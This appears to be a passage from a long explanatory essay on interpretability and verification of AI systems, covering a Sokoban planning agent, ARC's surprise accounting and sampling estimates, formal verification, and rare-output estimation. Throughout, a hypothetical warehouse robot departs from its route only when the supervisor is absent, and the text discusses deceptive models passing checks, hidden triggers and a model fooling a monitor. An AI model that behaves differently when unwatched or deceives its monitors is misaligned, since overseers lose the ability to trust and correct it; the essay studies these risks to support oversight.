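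Alignment researchers are interested in this network because it may be a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which might not be the goal its developers intended. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the post that announced the open-source copy of the agent, calls it one. But the 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because the team could find no such value. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of a path's activation serves as this value. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a 2026 conference talk, call this strength "sort of a value function". That wording seems about right. The network does hold several partial paths at once and select one, but the strength of a path does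 not reflect the cost of its steps, which was part of the reward in training.

### Erasing, rewriting and scaling

To test which channels matter, the team erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their values from the board. On medium levels, erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the difference in group size explains only part of the gap. If the network normally solves about 77% of these levels, it would solve about 32% with the path channels erased and 69% with the others erased.

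They also rewrote channels during 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different step than it was about to. Rewriting the box and agent channels together succeeded in 88.1% of cases, the box channels alone in 86.3% and the agent channels alone in 53.2%. The rate for the agent channels is low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team included moves when it was. The two sets of next-action channels reached 98.9% and 99.7%.

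These are best-case scores, which count an edit as a success if it can produce any of the alternative steps. Average scores can be much lower. In the 2024 study, the probe for box directions scored 82.5% in the best case and 49.3% on average. The 88.1% would probably also be lower as an average.

The account also suggested a way to repair the agent. On boards much larger than those in training, the agent fails because path activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, and strengthening the kernels carries them further. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. It also solved zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide, up from 15. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan going round in a loop at 1.4. Multiplying only the path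 channels' own kernels worked less well, which fits poorly with the account's claim that those kernels do the planning.

The team also looked at four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the pattern in which paths suppress competing paths. This is good evidence that the design is not specific to one training run, although the team did not report repeating the erasing and rewriting experiments on these networks. The team also compared averages over many kernels, not single kernels. In the first network, most of the single kernels they displayed do not match the ideal pattern, although many differ only by a shift or an extra square or two.

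### Predicting moves without running the network

The path channels predict the agent's moves well, including some dozens of steps ahead. But getting the channels' values requires running the network, so these predictions test the labels more than the algorithm. In the prediction test, a person or a program would use a level and the five steps above to work out the agent's next move without running the network. Taufeeque and colleagues report no such test.

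They describe two habits that the account can't predict. First, the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, apparently to save walking. Nobody knows what makes it switch, and since every training level has four boxes, this could affect many moves. Second, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the agent chooses, even when the change seems irrelevant and the new plan is no better.

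### Does the named mechanism suffice?

Most of the causal evidence shows that the agent needs its path channels. The closest thing to a test of whether they are also sufficient was erasing the other 37 channels, after which the agent kept about 90% of its solve rate. This is a good result, but the erasure was partial, because those channels lost only what they had stored from the previous step and could still do new work within the current one. Sixteen of the 37 were next-action and object channels, which the explanation also relies on. The other 21 have no label, and there is no score for erasing them alone.

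For simplicity, the analysis also mostly leaves out the cell state, a second store of memory in each layer. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step cut the solve rate by 21%. The solve rate is also a weak measure of the explanation's fidelity.

Researchers can explain an algorithm correctly and still mispredict the agent's behaviour if they don't follow the algorithm to the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the chess network Leela ranks the right move first in its middle layers but plays a different one. Look-ahead works normally in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of its winning chances is higher for the right move than for the one it plays. But the late layers favour safe play, and the right move is usually a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues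 steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Someone who understood only the look-ahead would have expected Leela to play the right move in all of them.

The explanation of DRC(3,3) is stronger on this point. Rewriting the last set of next-action channels changes the agent's step 99.7% of the time, so later parts of the network could rarely override them. It is less certain how the paths determine what those channels contain, because edits to the paths themselves worked less often.

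### What the short description leaves over

Five steps and a table of labels are much shorter than 1.29 million numbers, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not count the bits in their explanation or in what it fails to explain. One of their checks gives a rough idea of how much is left unexplained. They tried to predict each channel's values from the positions of objects and the agent's later moves, and the correlation with the real values averaged 66% for box channels, 51% for agent channels and 48% for combined ones. Squaring these figures suggests that the labels account for roughly 44%, 26% and 23% of the variation. The team treat the correlations as lower bounds because the method was too simple to capture paths that the network considers and rejects.

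The unlabeled channels reached 40%, not far below the combined group. The team's notes on some combined channels contain question marks or the word "unclear". The count of 21 unexplained channels is therefore probably too low, or at least the distinction between explained and unexplained channels is less clear than it appears in the table.

The final block of neurons may be highly compressible. It holds about 0.8 million of the network's parameters, and the 2024 study replaced it with a probe that has 135. The probe chose the same action 77.9% of the time on medium levels. This was enough to play many levels, including larger boards that the original block can't handle. But the probe is a poor copy of the policy. If its errors were independent, it would match ten moves in a row only about 8% of the time.

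The obvious next experiment is to write a stand-alone program from the explanation, with ideal kernels in place of the learned ones, and compare its moves with the agent's. This comparison would test prediction and causal sufficiency together, and the program's length would give a first measure of compression. Nobody appears to have published such a program. In the 2026 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues still describe the network as partially reverse-engineered.

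In their talk, they suggest the network as a test case for automating this kind of research. Du and Chung tried something similar in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). They gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent, asked whether it plans, and checked the reports against 11 findings from Bush and colleagues. The AI agents had no web access and recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They may have seen the original paper in training, but other research systems built on the same models recovered less than 20%, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result. The AI agents were good at finding what the network represents but weaker at interventions, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. They had the most trouble with the algorithm, which human researchers have also not fully explained.

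### Which boards the account covers

This explanation's clearest advantage over most circuits is its coverage. A kernel has the same weights at every square of every board, so a claim about what it computes holds for all of them, whereas a circuit found by running a model on certain prompts may hold only for those prompts. The explanation also accounts for why paths fade on large boards outside the training levels, well enough that the problem can be partly fixed.

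The evidence for what the kernels do together, however, comes from samples. The team ran their experiments on standard levels like those in training and on a few levels of their own design. Even a single board with no inner walls allows about 24 trillion arrangements of four boxes, four targets and the agent, and the agent's memory multiplies the number of states. The 10,000 moves in the rewriting experiment are a tiny sample of these states.

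The explanation is weakest for the unlabelled channels. The team note that these channels are not very useful, which is a fair conclusion about the levels they tested. But one of them could respond only to some rare arrangement of boxes and then redirect the agent. On ordinary levels it would show no pattern to label, and erasing it would not hurt the agent's performance. There is no sign that DRC(3,3) contains such a channel, but these experiments would not have distinguished it from a useless one.

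## Measuring an explanation by how much it compresses

To apply the compression test to the explanation of the Sokoban agent, researchers would add the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits needed to list its errors. The total is the explanation's description length. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking out one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

A vague explanation is short but leaves a long list of errors, while a table of every action is long but has no errors. The combined length of the explanation and its list of errors is low only when the explanation captures a pattern that someone would otherwise have to spell out case by case.

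### The warehouse log in bits

Suppose the warehouse supervisor wants to send a colleague the robot's actions over 10,000 logged steps. The colleague already knows the robot's cell at each step and whether the supervisor was present. There are four possible actions, so without an explanation each one takes 2 bits to send, and the full list takes 20,000 bits.

"It heads for the depot" gets 99.5% of the actions right, which leaves 50 exceptions. There are about 2^450 ways to choose 50 steps out of 10,000, so specifying which steps they are takes about 450 bits. Specifying which of the three other actions the robot took each time takes another 50 × log₂ 3, or about 80 bits, for a total of about 530 bits.

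Stating the rules also takes bits. Suppose the two people share a vocabulary of about a thousand conditions and a thousand destinations, so that naming a condition or a destination takes about 10 bits. The depot rule then takes 10 bits, and a second rule, "when the supervisor is absent, it heads for the side door", takes 20.

| Explanation | Bits for the rules | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
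| None | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Depot rule | 10 | 530 | 540 |
| Depot rule and side-door rule | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The side-door rule raises fidelity by only half a percentage point, but it makes the description 18 times shorter because the exceptions follow a pattern. If they were random wheel slips, no short rule would cover them and the total would stay near 540.

This only works if the log contains at least two exceptions. Listing one would take about 15 bits, less than the 20 bits needed for the side-door rule, so the shortest description would list it as a one-off and omit the rule. Listing two would take about 29 bits, so stating the rule would be shorter. If the supervisor never left during the 10,000 steps, there would be no exceptions to list, and the shortest description would be the depot rule alone.

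The 30 bits also describe only the robot's actions, not how its network produces them. A count that measures how well someone understands the network has to involve the network's weights.

### Shorter proofs need more understanding

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without testing every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

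The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most.

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program uses a network's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy, and the argument shows that this figure is never too high for any network of this design. Since the argument is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proofs, including these:

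| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Treat the routes through the network separately | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention grows with the size of the number | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The 34-million-step proof shows that the network handles a sequence correctly if it handles certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers, so the program has to check only those. The shorter proofs also avoid checking every combination of three numbers, but writing them requires knowing what the attention head does.

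The team measured understanding by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions. Running every sequence requires no assumptions, so it leaves 2^30 numbers, one for each of the 64 possible outputs on each sequence. The 34-million-step proof leaves 2^14, and the shorter proofs leave 2^12 or 2^13.

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume that anything it doesn't explain does as much damage as possible, whereas researchers testing a circuit can replace the rest of the network with its average. The proof that guarantees 34.9%, for example, allows two parts of the network to do as much damage as possible at the same time, even if no single sequence would make both happen. Accounting for what the parts have in common doubles the guarantee without making the proof much longer.

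Some errors can't be fixed this way. The attention calculation multiplies several weight matrices, and simplifying each one introduces a small error. In practice these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but Gross and colleagues could not find a short explanation for this. A proof that allowed for the worst combination gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large to guarantee anything useful. They suspect larger networks will often have the same problem.

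The accuracy of an explanation mattered too. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, and these proofs gave better guarantees for networks where the assumption was closer to true.

This is good evidence that proof length and understanding are connected, at least in one-layer networks with a very simple task. The guarantees are less useful to an overseer, because even 95.3% accuracy leaves room for nearly 800,000 wrong answers, and a single wrong answer is enough for a hidden trigger.

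### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody at the time had proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone would guess so, because there is no known reason for zeros to be more or less common than other digits.

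ARC wants explanations of networks to work in the same way. Whoever writes one should assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and make a best guess on that basis. The guess may change if someone finds another connection. When ARC explained the largest-number network this way, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but they come with no guarantee.

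ARC measures the quality of such an explanation by how much surprise remains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of an explanation is one bit for each fact it relies on that had two equally likely possibilities. The surprise remaining given the explanation is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the explanation assigns to what the network does.

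ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

- **No explanation:** each output had an even chance of being TRUE, so the total is 256 bits.
- **The final gate is an OR:** noticing this costs 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so each TRUE is now worth only log₂(4/3) bits. The total falls to about 107.
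- **The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern:** this costs another 15 bits and saves slightly more than 15, so the total is still about 107.
- **Each AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa:** this costs another 7 bits. The bottom half now always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. No surprise is left in the outputs, and the total is 23 bits.

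Someone looking for quick savings could easily have stopped at 107, because the pattern of NOT gates saves almost nothing until they also notice the pattern of ANDs and ORs.

Description length would give a different result in this case. The shortest description of the outputs is "always TRUE", which takes hardly any bits but doesn't explain why these gates always output TRUE.

ARC judges whether an explanation is good enough by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that went into the circuit. Selecting one candidate out of 2^k takes k bits of optimisation. ARC chose the top half of the circuit at random and then built the rest to match, which fixed 23 two-way choices. About one random circuit in 8 million would match on all 23. The selection accounts for all 23 bits of surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

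Under surprise accounting, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a set of facts, unless another explanation has a lower total. The warehouse robot's 200 actions take 400 bits as a table and 30 bits as two rules, so the table is a poor explanation. If the 200 actions were random, no other explanation would have a lower total than the table.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

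In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a post introducing a collection of very small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The post defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from the network's structure instead of from sample runs. ARC considers a network fully understood when the estimate's total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network.

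The networks ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number x at a time and update a few hidden neurons h:

new h = ReLU(W × old h + w × x)

W and w are weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, the network scores each position and picks the one with the highest score.

The smallest network has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 pairs. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. In the other two, the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,048.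 The remaining mismatch implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 parameters and for whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions
- 22 bits for the two near-matches, each of which had a chance of about 1 in 2^11

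The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC says this plausibly equals the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. That is a reasonable guess, but ARC did not measure the optimisation. The number of bits needed to store the weights sets an upper limit, 320 if each parameter takes 32, and the true figure could be well below that.

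Checking every region separately won't work for much deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network that takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC had to use approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smallest network.

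The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and it reads ten numbers. It is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out, at least approximately, what five of the neurons do. Suppose the network has just read 3, 7 and 5. Neuron 2 holds 7, the largest number before the latest one. Neuron 4 holds 0, because the 5 did not raise the maximum. Neuron 6 takes the maximum of every number except the second-to-last, which is the 7, and subtracts the latest number. This gives 5 − 5, so it also holds 0.

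Leaving numbers out is a sensible way to do the task, since the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when you leave out the largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one.

But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 to them. ARC's descriptions of five of the 16 are only approximate, and the errors grow for the more complex neurons. The other 11 have many more strong connections to one another. ARC calls its explanation incomplete because the explanation could not be used to produce a good estimate of the 95.3%. The Sokoban agent has about 3,000 times as many parameters.

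### Competing with random sampling

ARC finds full understanding hard to work with as a target, so it mostly uses a more practical one, matching the accuracy of random sampling. When a network's output is averaged over N random inputs, the expected squared error of that average is the output's variance divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

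Suppose a network M takes a context c and an input x, and an estimator G receives the network and an explanation e. The conjecture is that for every network there is an e, not much longer than the network's own weights, for which

average over c of [G(M, e, c) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

when G takes about as long as N runs of the network. The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, e could simply state the network's average output, and G could repeat it. With it, G has to answer for many randomly chosen contexts, such as different starting cells for the warehouse robot.

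ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the rough idea is that G's estimates may never rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. G checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. G must output 100/2^n, because nothing yet shows that the checked inputs are related to the rest. ARC wants this restriction because a deceptive model could behave well on every case that anyone checks.

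Structure can make up for the lost information. For example, suppose a circuit has 100 inputs and outputs TRUE 49% of the time. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 50%. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first 10 inputs matter, G can check all 1,024 combinations of their values and get the exact answer.

### Progress since AlgZoo

ARC ends its post with a challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does. To make sure that a method hasn't succeeded by luck, ARC suggests testing it on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights.

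Readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network. One found that the values of four neurons mostly depend on the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network makes no mistakes if all but the two largest inputs are set to zero, so its errors come from interference by the other eight. But these accounts rely heavily on observing the neurons as the network runs, whereas the challenge requires someone to deduce the accuracy from the weights. No published answer appears to have done this. At the end of August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

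There has been more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain stacks of layers with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average value of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for greater accuracy, how groups of three or four do. These statistics are called cumulants. The average at the last layer is the estimate of the network's expected output.

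Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU, which is not a polynomial, also supported the result. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracks groups of four neurons did worse than sampling.

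ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd then ran a contest to find better methods. Its first main phase used networks with 32 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's review of the published entries, explains that cumulant methods did poorly because small errors at each layer accumulate through the network. The improvement from ARC's third-order method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. However, the top-ranked entrants had not published their methods, so the review can't rule out a better one.

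For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant method that was in about tenth place.

These advances improve estimates for random networks, which have learned nothing, so they don't yet show that anyone can explain what a network learns in training. ARC hopes to handle random networks first and then adapt its methods to each step of training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to distil one random network into a smaller one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the smaller network has begun to learn. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC says that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of learned or otherwise special structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge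 red flag".

### The choice of vocabulary

Every bit count depends on a choice of language. The side-door rule took 20 bits because the shared vocabulary included the supervisor's absence. If the two people had to define a supervisor in terms of camera pixels, the rule might take thousands of bits, and a list of 50 exceptions would be shorter. The final OR gate in ARC's circuit took 1 bit to specify because ARC considered only AND and OR. Specifying it among all 16 possible two-input gates would take 4 bits. ARC calls the set of alternatives a reference class. It accepts that its choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary and has not found a general way to choose one.

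Description length isn't the only measure of simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare it with the number of entities an explanation mentions and the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. They note that different measures can rank explanations differently. Counting entities alone would favour "it heads for the depot", which leaves out the supervisor and the side door.

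The usual reply is that people have to define a new word only once, while the savings grow with the data. In a log of 10 million steps, encoding the exceptions to the depot rule would take about 530,000 bits, so even a very long definition of "supervisor" would shorten the total description. This reply works well for common behaviour but is much weaker for behaviour that has occurred only two or three times, where the choice of vocabulary can determine whether the shortest description includes a rule or treats the exceptions as flukes.

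ARC's other way of judging explanations avoids the problem of counting bits by comparing an estimate's error with that of sampling, for the same amount of computation. However, it no longer defines full understanding, because an estimate can match sampling and still leave a lot unexplained.

### Explanations that only a computer can read

ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to produce an estimate. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

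An explanation that nobody can follow seems acceptable if the overseer wants the answer to a particular question, such as how often an agent would try to escape human control. A reliable number would still be useful, especially for behaviour too rare to turn up in samples. But someone still has to think of the right thing to estimate. ARC plans to ask one broad question, using a second AI system to flag any catastrophic output, but it acknowledges that a model smarter than this detector could fool it.

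The algorithm also needs an explanation as input, and it may be impossible to find one by studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does with each input. If training or an adversary did this to a network, studying its weights would not produce an explanation. ARC therefore wants to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. It conjectures that this would take at most a constant multiple of the computation used for training, and would consider doubling the computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

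### Explaining an average instead of an action

A mechanistic estimate of accuracy explains why a network does well on average, but an overseer may need to know about one action. For the warehouse robot, an estimate that ignores the side door would put the share of steps that match the depot route at 100%. The true share in the log is 99.5%, so the estimate is off by 0.5 percentage points, while 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.7. The estimate is therefore as accurate as sampling, even though it misses the errand.

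Choosing the contexts differently would reveal the problem. If half the contexts had no supervisor, the same estimate would be wrong by 50 percentage points in those contexts, because the routes to the depot and the side door begin with the same step in only half of the cells. ARC also wants its methods to work for any quantity, not only accuracy, so an overseer could ask directly about unwatched steps. Both approaches again depend on someone thinking of the case where the supervisor is absent.

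ARC's proposal for single actions is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Once researchers know why a model usually performs well, they would check whether the same mechanism produced a particular output, and flag the output if it didn't. This would expose an agent that had found a different way to look good, even if its output seemed fine. But according to ARC, nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and most of the work on it is on hold while researchers try to explain averages.

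## Covering the states that were never tested

An explanation can claim to hold on average, or to hold in every state of some region. Let e(s) be the action that the explanation predicts in state s. An average claim is about a state distribution D:

e(s) = π(s) with probability at least 1 − ε, for a state s drawn at random from D

A universal claim is about a region R of the state space:

e(s) = π(s) for every s in R

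"It heads for the depot" is correct as an average claim about the warehouse log, with ε = 0.005. The sentence is also correct as a universal claim about the 100 states in which the supervisor is present, but not about all 200 states. When a region is too large to test in full, tests alone support only average claims about it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent draws from D. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

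p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, the tests would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound after n clean tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. An agent that takes ten million steps a year would then fail 3,000 times.

If the warehouse supervisor is absent for only one step in a million, instead of one in a hundred, a sample of 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of including an unwatched step. The chance of seeing the robot depart from the depot route is about 0.5%, because both routes begin with the same step in half of the cells. It would take about six million steps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one departure, and more if absences come in long stretches. A model can likewise respond to a rare trigger in a way that ordinary testing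 will not reveal.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If the supervisor starts working from home, the one-in-a-million state becomes the normal one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives this kind of shift as a main reason to care about behaviour too rare to appear in training, along with the fact that a deployed system may handle far more inputs than it did in training.

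### How many states a language model has

Wu and Hilton's models were tiny by current standards, with at most four layers. They had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and the longest test inputs were 34 tokens. If any token can appear in any position, the number of such inputs is

48,262^34 ≈ 10^159

Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion random texts from each of eight distributions to measure how often certain outputs appeared. That is a huge test for such small models, but it covers almost none of the 10^159 possible texts.

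An agent can have 100,000 tokens in its context, which allows about 10^468,000 different texts. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the agent will never receive, so this figure overstates the problem. But if only two tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be about 10^30,000 texts, far too many to test.

### Asking a solver about every state

Formal verification can settle a claim about all states without testing them one by one. The user supplies the network and conditions that define a region of inputs and the unsafe outputs. The verifier then either proves that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output or finds one that does. Solvers did this for the decision tree that played toy Pong, but neural networks are much harder to verify.

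The difficulty comes from the number of cases. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with k of them can have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons. That is about 17 million for 24 neurons and 10^30 for 100. Verifiers avoid checking most combinations by calculating a range for each neuron that is guaranteed to contain its value. These ranges are often too wide, so a verifier may fail to prove a property that is true.

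Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, used a solver to find the reasons for a policy's decisions. A state is a list of facts, and a partial state z keeps only some of them. It explains action a if the policy chooses a in every state that contains those facts, whatever the other facts are:

π(s) = a for every state s that contains z

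To find a short explanation, the algorithm starts with the full state and tries removing each fact in turn. The solver searches for values of the missing facts that would change the decision. If there are none, the fact stays out. The result is minimal because, if any remaining fact were removed, some values of the missing facts could change the decision.

Suppose the warehouse robot steps east from the third column. The column alone explains this, since the robot steps east from there in every row, with or without a supervisor. In the eighth column, explaining a step east takes two facts, the column and the supervisor's presence. The second fact should worry the supervisor, because an honest robot's step east wouldn't depend on whether the supervisor was there. This warning comes from a *watched* state, so nobody has to see the robot misbehave. Fifteen such explanations cover all 200 states.

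Selvey and colleagues point out that an irrelevant fact in a minimal explanation should raise questions about the policy. In their example, a driver has to pay a road toll. The explanation of the policy's plan to withdraw cash includes the fact that it is sunny, because in the rain the policy would have had the driver buy an online pass.

They also explained whole sequences of actions. The obvious method gives the solver one copy of the network for each step, which quickly becomes too much for the solver to handle. Their algorithm uses the known effects of each action to work out which facts still hold at each step, then checks the decisions separately. The number of solver calls is at most the number of steps times the number of facts, and the algorithm ran 5 to 10 times faster than the obvious method.

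The tasks were still small: stacking up to ten blocks, carrying up to 15 balls between two rooms, sliding tiles on a two-by-two grid, and parking two cars. For 14 balls, the plan had 41 steps and the algorithm called the solver 1,442 times. Most explanations in the ball-carrying task used a quarter of the input facts. The team had trained the networks to have few active parts, and ordinary networks for larger tile and parking puzzles were too big for the solver. The method also needs an exact model of what each action does, which is easy to write for blocks but very hard for an agent that sends emails.

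### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so its faithfulness score is an average over that sample. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits that match the full network on every input in a region. They feed the same input to the circuit and the network, and use a verifier to check whether any input in the region can make the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. They remove components one at a time, leaving each one out only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches.

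They tried this on four image networks. Each region contained every image within a small distance of three examples. For comparison, they ran the same search but tested the circuit only on sampled images. The table shows how many of the circuits found by sampling matched the network across the whole region, and how long it took to find a circuit with a proof.

| Network's task | Components | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Average time for a proven circuit |
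|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding an aircraft along a runway | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Classifying small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The sampling search took less than a second on average, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters for the photographs compared with 16 for the sampled circuits.

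Hadad and colleagues also addressed the choice of replacement values, which had a large effect on the circuit for in-context learning. They proved that the circuit works with any values the rest of the network could take on inputs from a region, instead of setting the rest to zero or its average. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test.

Proof also helps with minimality. Suppose a circuit has three components, and two of them cancel each other out. Removing either of the two breaks the circuit, so each seems necessary, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues show that if a circuit has both kinds of guarantee, over suitably chosen regions, then adding components can never break it. A search that removes one component at a time then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it.

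These are universal claims about parts of neural networks, which is a big improvement on averages, but the regions they cover are tiny. If we slightly change each pixel in a photo of a warehouse with a supervisor, the image still shows the supervisor. A circuit could therefore match the robot's network everywhere in the region around that photo, and we could still not know what the robot does when it is alone.

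It is doubtful that the method can handle much larger networks. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make the conclusions irrelevant. Selvey and colleagues ran into a version of this and excluded ten problems in which the solver's numerical errors were too large. Hadad and colleagues reply that verifiers are improving quickly and that their method will improve with them. That seems right, but a language model is so much larger than 72 filters that steady progress may not be enough.

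Hatfield-Dodds also objects that, even with a perfect verifier, someone would still have to show that the proof's model of the world and its definition of safety match reality. He would rather researchers spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

### Estimating chances too small to sample

A less demanding goal is to estimate how likely a bad output is, even when it is too rare to appear in a sample. Wu and Hilton call this low probability estimation. Given a model M, an input distribution D and a test C that returns 1 for a bad output, the task is to estimate

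the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, for x drawn from D

With n samples, any probability far below 1/n almost always looks like zero, so sampling cannot distinguish one in 10^10 from one in 10^20.

One solution is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the bad output is more common, then corrects for the change. If an input has probability p(x) in the real distribution and q(x) in the new one, each bad output counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose the supervisor is really absent once in a million steps, and an engineer simulates 1,000 steps with the supervisor absent half the time. The robot leaves the depot route in about 250 of them. Each counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, so the engineer gets the correct estimate of 250 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in two million, from 1,000 steps instead of millions.

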